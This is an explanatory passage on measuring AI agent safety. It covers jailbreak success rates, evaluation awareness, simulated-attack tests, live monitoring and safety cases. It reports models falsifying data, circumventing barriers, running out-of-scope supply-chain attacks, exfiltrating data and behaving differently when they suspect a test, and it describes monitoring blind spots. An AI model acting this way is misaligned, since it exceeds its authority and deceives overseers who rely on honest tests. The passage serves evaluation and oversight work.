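Attackers, unlike most customers, plan their calls around the agent's weaknesses. An attacker who learns that the agent gives in to one arguing customer in five will argue on every call. The relevant violation rate is then 20% per call, and an attacker who makes ten independent calls has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of an attacker's goals that a judge counts as met. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities, which requires a *threat model*. The threat model specifies what counts as success, the attackers' goals, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and knowledge of the system.

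The number of attempts matters most in their main example. Huang and colleagues (not the Huang of the telecom study) compared a new jailbreak method with an older one on a Llama 2 model, and reported success rates of 89% for the new method and 31% for the older one. For each goal, the new method produced 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings for the randomness of the output, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The older method got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful response. The two success rates therefore don't show which method is better.

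Chouldechova and colleagues then sampled 49 responses to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% under nearly all settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the output became more random, because many prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A prompt with a 2% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 49 attempts 63% of the time. A vendor could therefore change a setting and make its product much easier to break by repeating a question, even though its single-attempt rate stayed the same.

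Repeating a prompt can work nearly as well as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Researchers asked Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, 160 unaltered prompts 50 times each with very random output, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most of the others reached less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate. The result is weak evidence about current models, but repetition is a good baseline for testers because a new attack method should at least beat it.

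Some prompts in an attack test may not ask for anything the rule prohibits. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories of prohibited use, and found their highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, in political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A prompt in another category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A high success rate on such prompts may only mean that the model answers legitimate questions, and a vendor could lower it by making the model refuse them.

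Astra's system card contains two measurements of prompt injection that lead to quite different impressions of progress:

| Test | Attack success before Astra | Attack success with Astra | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan's 1,810 curated attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

Gray Swan is an outside company that tests AI systems against attacks. The extra attempts don't explain the whole difference between Astra's two rates. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed only about 3% of the time, so the choice of attacks must matter too. OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist attacks. Astra may therefore have become better at resisting that attacker than others.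 A buyer who expects unfamiliar attackers should give Gray Swan's test more weight.

In 2025 and 2026, testers who adapted their attacks to a particular defence often defeated it, even though its developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How much effort an attack takes

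If skilled attackers can eventually defeat every system, testers can't distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one by recording only whether an attack succeeded. They can instead measure how much work the attack took.

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long its own expert attackers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and that the level of protection varied widely.

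When a jailbreak takes more hours to find, casual attackers are discouraged and the developer has more time to notice a series of suspicious requests and close the account. But the measured time depends on the team and its tools. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, the next user needs no skill and hardly any time. If a team gives up after 40 hours, its report should present the result as "more than 40 hours for this team", not as a sign that no jailbreak exists.

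Attackers' tools also improve, so figures for the effort needed to defeat safeguards go out of date. AISI's automated technique appeared two months after the trends report. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, according to Engadget. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168 on the same network. A vendor that reports such figures should therefore give the date and say what help the attackers had from AI.

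### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would with real customers. Nuclear shutdown software can't recognise a test, so the statistics that engineers developed for such systems don't account for this change in behaviour.

Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate about 200 times lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because testing lasted only three days and Astra showed awareness that it might be under evaluation. Astra's written reasoning mentioned this possibility in 41.1% of Apollo's samples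 at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the very high setting.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. In Souly and colleagues' simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they weren't real, the attacks would be much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. That possibility is not very reassuring, because in earlier incidents models from other companies wrongly called parts of their environment simulated and then acted against real systems.

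OpenAI uses *verbalized metagaming* to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. *Oversight gaming* is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI looks for both by having another model read the written reasoning, and suggests treating tests with a lot of metagaming like tests whose questions the model saw in training. This method misses any metagaming that the model doesn't write down. The problem is worse for Astra, because its reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's, according to OpenAI.

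A vendor can at least report separately the cases in which the agent doesn't mention being tested. Suppose the operator's agent passes 1,000 independent cases, but mentions in 400 of them that it may be in a test. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 0.3% with all the cases and 0.5% with the remaining 600. The second figure is less misleading but still imperfect, because the agent may suspect a test in the same situations in which it is likely to break a rule.

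Developers are also trying to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. The most detailed example is the replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks that produced Astra's severity flags. OpenAI built it in three steps:

1. OpenAI selected past conversations between its staff and coding agents for which it could reconstruct the files and other materials.
2. It kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, and had the new model produce that turn.
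3. Another language model simulated the responses of the software tools, and could run code in the reconstructed workspace.

To check how realistic the replayed runs were, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of original and replayed runs and asked it to pick the original. It picked Astra's replayed run instead 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected from a perfect imitation.

Even so, Astra's reasoning contained signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original traffic because several models produced it. Astra had 53% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such signs, so awareness that appears in the written reasoning doesn't explain Astra's advantage.

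The replay covers only programming by OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI describes it as a signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for customers. Only the final turn is new, so the replay can't show how a conversation would have gone if Astra had handled the work from the start.

A simpler remedy is to write tests after training has finished, so that the model can't have learned the answers. OpenAI did this for a test in which an agent meets a barrier, such as a denied login, and should respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. But a model may still recognize that a new test is a test. In NPR's report, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

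### Which system do the results describe?

A test can have realistic cases and an unsuspecting model, and still describe a different system from the one on sale. The simulation by Souly and colleagues is a good example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task:

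| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

The 29.2% comes from tests of a pre-release version of Astra without its cyber *classifiers*, the programs that detect and block harmful activity. Other language models simulated everything the agent acted on. AISI switched the classifiers off to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). That is the right test of the model's tendencies and of how much depends on the safeguards. Customers get Astra with the safeguards on, so the figure is not a violation rate for the product.

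Estimating a rate for the product also requires knowing how often the classifiers stop such attacks. If they stopped 95% of the runs that would otherwise have ended in an attack, the rate in the same situations would be about 1.5%. Blocking 95% of individual attempts would not be enough to reach that rate, because a blocked agent may try again.

When Astra asked for permission, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. That reply was also part of the configuration, and a person might have refused instead. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so having a person answer requests could lower Astra's rate but not the older models' rates.

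The figure also differs from the 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, that OpenAI's system card gave for AISI's test in early September. AISI was running follow-up experiments at the time, so the set-up or the definition of an attack may have changed. Anyone who quotes either percentage should name the publication it comes from.

Changes much smaller than removing a classifier can matter. OpenAI ran its simulated-workplace tests on four models, with and without the policy on when to ask for approval. These are the shares of cases with a misaligned outcome:

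| Model | Without approval policy | With approval policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, so a company that replaced the standard instructions with its own and left out the policy would have a much more dangerous agent than the right-hand column suggests. The policy barely affected Astra's overall rate. It reversed the order of Luna and Sol, but the differences between those two are small enough that they may be due to chance.

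Errors in the test configuration are another risk. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it first ran the test with the wrong settings. A security officer should compare the configuration in the test log with the one in the contract, item by item.

### What live monitoring adds

Violation statistics from live use avoid several of these problems because they cover real cases, in the proportions that occur in practice, on the configuration customers have. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour in all external use of Astra where the model calls tools. Astra's system card came out at launch, so its violation rates come from tests and simulations rather than from this monitoring.

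Violation rates from live use are hard to compare. OpenAI says it used the replay partly to avoid confounding effects in real usage. For example, people may give a new model harder tasks or broader permissions, and its violation rate could then rise even if it would break fewer rules than the old one under the same conditions. Changing what the monitor looks for can also shift the rate. OpenAI recently expanded the categories of misaligned behaviour it tracks from 6 to 11, which would tend to produce more flags for the same behaviour.

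The largest gap is violations that nobody detects. Suppose the operator's agent handles 20,000 live calls about ended contracts in a year, and that staff confirm 40 violations among the calls its monitor flags. The confirmed rate is 0.2%. How many violations there really were depends on the share that the monitor catches:

| Share of violations caught | Estimated violations | Estimated violation rate |
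|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 0.25% |
| 40% | 100 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 400 | 2% |

The operator can estimate how many violations the monitor missed by having people check a random sample of unflagged calls. If all 500 calls in a sample are clean, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the unflagged calls contain a violation. That allows for up to about 120 missed violations, or 160 in total, so the violation rate is at most 0.8%. This bound is four times the confirmed rate, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about the monitor.

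A second, independent way of finding violations also helps estimate how many the monitor misses. Suppose the billing department compares active lines with contract records for some of the same calls and finds 25 wrongly restored lines, 20 of which the monitor had also caught. The monitor then seems to catch about 80% of violations, so if it caught 40 in all, the total is about 50. The estimated total will be too low if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases.

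An alert from a separate channel of this kind led AISI to discover its July incident. CyberScoop reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovery, which is quick, but that hour excludes any time between an agent first breaking the rules and staff noticing.

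## How is the evidence combined into one argument?

By now the mobile operator could have a pass rate, violation counts for each rule, upper bounds, error rates for its judge and a gate on one tool. These pieces of evidence differ in strength, and some are about different systems. The operator has to combine them in an assurance case without claiming more than they support.

### A ledger of obligations

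Huang does this with a ledger in which each line is an obligation. An obligation names a configuration, a rule, the situation in which the rule applies, and the claim that someone wants to make, which can be a test-set, rate or exact claim. Each piece of evidence has its own record, with the configuration tested, the type of claim it can support, the result, the test set or population, the assumptions behind it and the origin of its data. An assessor compares the records with the obligations and gives each obligation one of three statuses:

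- *Established*: the evidence matches the configuration and the claim, and its assumptions have support.
- *Addressed but not established*: an available method could settle the question but hasn't. It may have found a violation or too few applicable cases, or nobody may have run it yet.
- *Unaddressed*: no available method could settle the question.

These are some of the entries for the telecom study:

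| Obligation | Configuration | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rules without violations | Ordinary agent | Test-set | Established |
| The other 13 rules | Ordinary agent | Test-set | Addressed, violations found |
| No restoring after a record shows an ended contract | Gated agent | Exact | Established under assumptions |
| The other 19 rules | Gated agent | Test-set | Addressed, no runs yet |
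| No restoring after a contract has in fact ended | Both | Exact | Unaddressed |
| How often the agent breaks any rule | Both | Rate | Unaddressed |

An ordinary test report would probably leave out the two unaddressed obligations because nobody has results for them. The ledger also distinguishes a method that nobody has run from one that ran and found no violations, which look the same in a report that lists only violations.

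### Results from another configuration

The study doesn't show that any single system keeps all eight rules in this table. The ordinary agent kept seven and broke the eighth 30 times. The gated agent can't break the eighth, but nobody has run it on complete conversations to check the others. A vendor therefore can't combine the two results to claim that its agent keeps all eight. Huang's ledger allows certain steps from one claim to another, such as replacing a 1% bound with a weaker 2% bound, but no step changes the configuration that a claim covers.

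The operator has to repeat the whole test suite with the gate in place because, after a refusal, the agent might try to satisfy the customer in another way and break a rule it had always kept.

The argument also needs care about which population each piece of evidence covers. Huang counts results from attack tests as evidence about attacks, and they can't support a definite claim about ordinary calls without a further argument. Zhao gives an example from an earlier stage of development, in which a developer confirms that a data set contains no personal data. Once the developer trains a model on the data, Zhao's framework replaces that yes-or-no record with a measured score for how well the model resists attempts to find out what it memorised.

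### Why shared labels count as one witness

Huang counts two sources that share labels as a single piece of evidence, because they can agree without independently confirming a result. The monitor that Huang trained on the benchmark's scores agreed with the outcome check on 161 failed runs, while two unrelated methods would agree on about 93. But the monitor had mostly learned to predict the check's verdicts, and both missed ended contracts.

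A formula in Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, shows how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence raises confidence most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose the outcome check leaves an assessor 60% confident that an agent follows its policy. A monitor trained on the same verdicts would come back clean 95% of the time overall and 97% of the time if the claim is true, so a clean result raises confidence only to about 61%. An independent audit might come back clean 65% of the time overall and 95% of the time if the claim is true, so a clean result would raise confidence to about 88%.

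The program that checked all twenty rules was much closer to an independent source of evidence. It agreed with the outcome check on 178 failures, compared with the 171 expected by chance, and it flagged 95 runs that no other method flagged.

### What a gate can guarantee

The strongest entry in the ledger comes from the gate. The ended-contract rule looks forward in time, because it forbids restoring a line at any point after the record appears. A gate can't see the future, so Huang rewrites the rule to look back:

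G ∀ℓ (restore(ℓ) ⇒ ¬O ended(ℓ))

Here O means "at some point up to now". The agent may restore line ℓ only if no record so far has shown that the line's contract ended. The two versions are equivalent on a completed run, but the gate can check the second at the time of each call.

The guarantee holds if every relevant tool call passes through the gate, the gate has kept the earlier records, and the state it checks has not changed by the time the call takes effect. Each condition can fail in an ordinary way. For example, a tool for changing a customer's plan might also reactivate the line, or the gate might lose its history when a phone call drops and the customer rings back. A reviewer should look for such gaps in the code and the list of tools, since more test runs would do little to reveal them.

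A gate can only refuse actions, so it can enforce many security rules, such as "take no risky action without earlier approval" and spending limits, but not duties to act. For example, if a rule requires the agent to run a diagnostic after every repair, the operator could build a gate that blocks the customer's transfer until the diagnostic has run. But the agent could still end the conversation without running the diagnostic or transferring the customer. It would be safer to have ordinary software run the diagnostic after each repair, so that the agent is no longer responsible for it.

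### Adding the risks together

A buyer usually wants one statement about the whole system. If several obligations concern the same configuration and population, Huang adds their upper bounds, and also adds the chances that each bound is wrong. An exact claim adds zero to the total. A test-set claim has no bound for untested calls, so including even one leaves the total risk unknown.

Zhao's framework can combine components by taking the lowest score. In its example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and the combined system gets 0.6. Zhao calls this rule conservative and allows others. But if a system needs both parts to work, and they work 80% and 60% of the time, the system works at most 60% of the time, and only 40% if the parts never fail together. Adding the risks is better for safety rules, where one violation counts as a failure.

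### Recording doubts with Assurance 2.0

Huang's ledger covers claims that someone has written as formulas. Much of an assurance case is about the world around the system, such as whether staff would really switch off a dangerous model. Barrett and colleagues tried out a method for such arguments called Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety-critical systems. It has three stages:

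1. The developer builds a positive case, in which evidence supports the main claim through a series of explicit steps.
2. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case.
3. The developer lists the doubts that remain, and someone decides whether their risk is acceptable.

A defeater can challenge the claim itself, the quality of the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. For the operator, examples might be, respectively, a recording of a wrongly restored line, a log with missing entries, and the observation that test callers never argue. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should only restore the original confidence or raise it above that level.

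They applied the method to part of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyber misuse. One claim was that the developer could take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This depended on detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five, and switching the model off within one. It also assumed that no time passes between the three steps, which is easy to overlook.

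Some doubts were hard to address in the third stage. For example, if monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, someone has to assess its risk, but people can say little about the harm from an attack nobody has imagined.

### Turning confidence into a probability

Assurance 2.0 also offers two ways to calculate confidence in a claim from confidence in its parts. The product method multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the parts are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

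P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum of doubts doesn't require it, because the inequality is again the union bound, which holds however the doubts are related.

The example uses illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence behind its three steps. The argument also depends on four supporting assumptions, which makes seven parts in total. The product method gave a confidence of 0.2 in the seven-day claim, and the sum of doubts gave 0 because the doubts added up to more than 1. To reach 95% confidence by either method, each of the seven parts would need a probability of about 99.3%. In a full case with a hundred parts, each would need about 99.95%.

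Under this arithmetic, each assumption a developer admits to lowers the score, so a careful case can look worse than a careless one. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this with an adjustment factor or override a result by hand. Barrett and colleagues criticise these adjustments as ad hoc and subjective. The adjustments also make assessments hard to compare.

The input probabilities are uncertain too. To make them reproducible, Barrett and colleagues replaced human experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played 40 expert roles. The instances estimated a probability, saw a summary of one another's answers and revised their estimates, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, their estimates were better calibrated than Metaculus's own forecasts.

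The researchers then asked how likely eight doubts about the cyber argument were to prove justified. Seven of the answers fell between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, about models that scheme, was 19%. Ten repetitions gave similar results, so the method is repeatable. But one model played all fifty roles, so they don't count as independent experts, and these answers, unlike those to the Metaculus questions, could not be checked against an outcome.

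Practitioners are sceptical as well. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. Even Bloomfield and Rushby advise using the numbers for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument, which seems the right use for them. If a developer wants to show that a failure is rarer than some rate, they recommend stating the rate in the claim itself and supporting it with evidence.

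### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Safety cases usually concern deployment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines them that way. AISI's definition covers a "training or deployment context". This difference became important in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment and other agents got around restrictions during training.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

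The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* groups the safeguards under alignment training, containment and monitoring. They include write-once storage for transcripts, so that nobody can alter them, and limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the developer has to act. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

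Several senior managers would review each safety case, and each could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Research managers would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The automatic pause would not have helped in June, because staff responded to the alert about the agents' message board and let the test continue.

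A training run is hard to cover with a safety case because the model keeps changing. In Huang's terms, each saved version is a new configuration, so last week's good test results don't establish anything about today's model. The case has to rely more on containment and monitoring, which can stay fixed while the model changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, takes this approach. It reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before each new stage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that later that month the company called for industry-wide thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

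In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi wasn't sure the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

A team that has to build an argument for safety may stop asking whether the system is safe. The LessWrong post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this objection. Barrett and colleagues agree that this is a danger, and give the example of a developer who tests for hacking ability with tasks unlikely to reveal it.

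In reply, they propose dividing the work, as a court does. The developer argues for safety, and other people look for flaws, first within the company and then outside it. In one case they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. One of the people involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

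The comparison with a court is only partly reassuring, because a prosecutor can demand evidence, while outside reviewers of AI systems often see only what the developer gives them. In OpenAI's proposal, as listed by IT之家, the reviewers with a veto are all company managers, and the head of research is both a reviewer and someone responsible for the run. The biases of the developer and its critics cancel out only if the critics have access and time comparable to the developer's.

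Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in the LessWrong post, expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because writing them helps researchers think more clearly. Writing one made him consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment. This is a good reason for developers to write safety cases, but it reassures regulators less, because they see the finished argument and can't tell how honestly the developer looked for problems. Developers could help by stating before the tests which results would make them give up their safety claim.

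### A complete file for one rule

The following file is invented. The operator's rule is "Do not give a caller personal details about a customer until the caller has passed the identity check in this call." The vendor claims "99.4% pass" in its brochure for the agent.

The claim in the file is that, with 95% confidence, the agent breaks this rule in fewer than 1 in 100 of the calls where it applies. The rule applies when a caller asks for personal details before passing the check. The claim covers the configuration of 20 July and calls like those the operator recorded in the first half of the year.

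The file begins with an earlier configuration, from June. The vendor tested it in 5,000 runs, of which 4,970 passed an outcome check, which is the source of the 99.4% figure. The rule applied in 200 of the runs. A language model read those 200 logs and people reviewed its flags, confirming violations in 24 runs, or 12% of the 200. All 24 had passed the outcome check, because reading out an address leaves no record in the customer database.

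The file contains the logs of all 24 violations, and 20 more logs that an outside witness drew at random from the 200 applicable cases before anyone had judged them. Three of those 20 contain a violation, which is close to the overall rate. One violation is written up in full:

| Step | Entry in the test log |
|---|---|
| 1 | Caller says she is the customer's sister and asks where the last bill went |
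| 2 | Agent looks up the customer's record, which includes the address |
| 3 | Agent reads out the address |
| 4 | Agent asks for the account PIN; the caller gets it wrong and fails the check |
| 5 | Agent refuses to change the account and ends the call |
| 6 | Outcome check: account unchanged, pass |

The agent did the same in 6 of 10 repeats. In 22 of the 24 violations, the details came from the lookup tool, and in the other two they came from staff notes on the account.

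The vendor made two repairs. A gate now blocks record lookups until the caller has passed the check. The agent still needs the notes to handle calls, so a filter removes addresses and birth dates from them, though it may miss some.

The repairs created a new configuration, so none of the June results count towards the claim. For the retest, the vendor randomly drew 600 recorded calls in which the rule applied, a number it had fixed in advance, and ran each once with a simulated caller. The judge flagged five runs, but human reviewers found no violation in any of them. Twenty repeats of the sister's call also produced no violations. In 300 further calls where the caller had passed the check, the agent gave the requested details in 296 and needlessly repeated the check in the other four.

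Two figures go into the bound, so the vendor allows each a 2.5% chance of being wrong:

- With no violations in 600 cases, the upper bound is 0.61% for violations that the judge would catch.
- The judge caught 57 of 60 known violations, so it catches at least 86%.

The corrected bound is 0.61% / 0.86 ≈ 0.71%, which is below the 1% in the claim. The file ends with the ledger:

| Obligation | Claim | Status | Evidence or remaining doubt |
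|---|---|---|---|
| June configuration keeps the rule | Test-set | Addressed, not established | 24 violations in 200 cases |
| July configuration keeps the rule in ordinary calls | Rate, below 1% | Established under assumptions | Simulated callers may be easier to deal with than real ones; the 60 known violations were planted |
| July configuration makes no lookup before the check | Exact | Established under assumptions | Every lookup must pass through the gate |
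| July configuration keeps the rule when callers try to trick it | Rate | Unaddressed | No attack tests |
| Callers who pass the check are who they claim to be | Exact | Unaddressed | The log shows only that the check succeeded |

One of these doubts is that planted violations may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the judge may catch fewer than 86% of natural violations. The bound stays below 1% as long as the judge catches at least 62% of them. A security officer can assess whether that is likely more easily than they can interpret the vendor's statement that it is "90% confident" in its judge.

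### The file beside "99.4% pass"

A buyer could conclude from the brochure that the agent usually finished its tasks in some set of tests. The agent could have scored the same 99.4% whether it never disclosed anyone's details or disclosed them in all 200 cases where the rule applied. The figure also comes from tests of the June configuration, which the vendor no longer sells.

The file shows that the agent used to disclose details in about 1 in 8 such calls, how this happened and what the vendor changed. The July agent probably does so in fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary calls. Nobody knows how it would respond to a fraudster, so an operator worried about identity theft could ask for attack tests or have staff handle callers who ask for someone else's details.

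The file covers one rule, and the operator would need a separate file for payments, contracts and any other area where a violation would be serious. It also doesn't replace the pass rate, because an agent could never break this rule and still leave most customers without a working phone. The vendor should measure the pass rate again for the July configuration, since a gate that blocks lookups could also stop the agent from finishing legitimate work.

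## What do security officers, auditors and regulators ask to see?

The operator's file for its identity-check rule follows no standard format. Security officers already ask many software suppliers for an auditor's report on their controls and a report on an attempt to break into their systems. Neither report usually covers how an AI agent behaves, but both describe failures in far more detail than a pass rate does. Regulators have also begun to demand AI test records, ranging from signed test logs to a published summary.

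### What a SOC 2 report lists

A SOC 2 report is an independent auditor's report on a supplier's *controls*, the measures it takes to prevent or detect problems, such as requiring a manager to approve every software change before it goes live. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. *Illustrative SOC 2® Report with Illustrative System Description* (2023), a model from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, contains a statement by management, a description of the system, the auditor's report, and the tests of controls with their results.

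ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) is a real example, from a British cloud-hosting company, for the year to July 2025. Its tables of tests fill about 120 pages. These are three of the rows, shortened:

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Management approves system changes before they go live | Inspected change tickets for a sample of changes | No exceptions |
| Security updates run on a set schedule | Inspected the settings and one example job | No exceptions |
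| Staff acknowledge the handbook and code of conduct every year | Inspected signed acknowledgements for a sample of employees | 25 of 25 had not acknowledged them |

An *exception* is a case in which the control did not work as the company described. In the third row, the control failed for every employee in the sample. If the auditor chose those 25 at random, we can be 95% confident that the control failed for at least 89% of the staff. Management replied that gaps often occur because of sickness and maternity leave, which can hardly explain all 25 failures. The auditor did not examine this reply.

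The auditor still concluded that the controls operated effectively "in all material respects". That is defensible because the opinion covers whether the controls as a whole gave reasonable assurance of security, and an unsigned handbook rarely leads to a security breach. But a buyer who read only the opinion would not learn that one control had failed every time.

The table has weaknesses too. The row with the failure gives the sample size, but the rows on software changes and suppliers mention only "a sample", so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from them. In other tests, the auditor only read a policy. For emergency changes, the auditor confirmed that written procedures existed. That doesn't show that staff followed them, much as finding the refund policy in an agent's prompt doesn't show that the agent follows it.

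Buyers also have to check the scope. The examination left out Microsoft Azure, which ANS Group uses for cloud hosting, and any controls that customers must operate themselves. A company selling an agent built on another developer's model could likewise leave out the model. ContractPod Technologies supplies AI-based software, and its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) covers security, availability and confidentiality, but a company could meet all three criteria even if its AI gave customers wrong answers.

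### How auditors choose a sample

SOC 2 has no fixed sample size, but the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (GAO, 2025) gives sample sizes for audits of US federal finances. For a control that operates more often than once a week, an auditor who expects no failures can test 45 items. If none fails, the auditor can be 90% confident that the control fails less than 5% of the time. The same conclusion holds with one failure in 78 items or two in 105.

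Tests of whether an agency complied with a law need at least 32 items at 80% confidence if the agency's own compliance controls are effective, and at least 58 at 95% confidence if they aren't. An organisation with weak controls therefore has to show more cases without violations.

A 5% limit would be very loose for many safety rules. An operator with 20,000 calls a year about ended contracts could wrongly restore 1,000 lines without exceeding the limit. GAO accepts 90% confidence because auditors usually gather other evidence too, such as by checking the accounts themselves. Inspecting an item also takes a person's time. Agent runs cost much less, so an AI vendor has little excuse for stopping at 45 runs.

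The manual's procedures are more useful to AI testers than its sample sizes:

- The auditor defines the population and what counts as a failure when planning the test.
- If the control doesn't apply to an item, such as a cancelled cheque in a test of payment approvals, the auditor replaces it with another. This keeps the denominator to applicable cases.
- If the documents for an item are missing and no other check is possible, the item counts as a failure. A vendor that followed this rule would count its inconclusive runs as violations.
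- If too many items fail, the auditor can't simply add more and read the result off the same table. Doing so would give a weak control a second chance to pass.

### What a penetration-test report contains

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's permission. PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), from the body that sets security standards for payment cards, outlines what the report should contain. Most of the parts have a counterpart in tests of an AI agent:

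| Part of the report | What it contains | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The systems tested and the reasons for including them | The configuration |
| Limitations | Restrictions on hours, time or bandwidth | Days of access, attempts per attack |
| Narrative | How the testing went, including any interference | The test log |
| Findings | How an attacker could use each weakness, its severity and the systems affected | Worked examples |
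| Retest | Both dates, the original findings and the new results | Results for the repaired configuration |

The report should also include weaknesses that the testers noticed but failed to exploit, and explain how they ranked the severity of each one. The guidance recommends that testers keep evidence, such as screenshots and raw tool output, and provide it on request. A checklist for readers includes whether the testers are independent of the people who manage the system.

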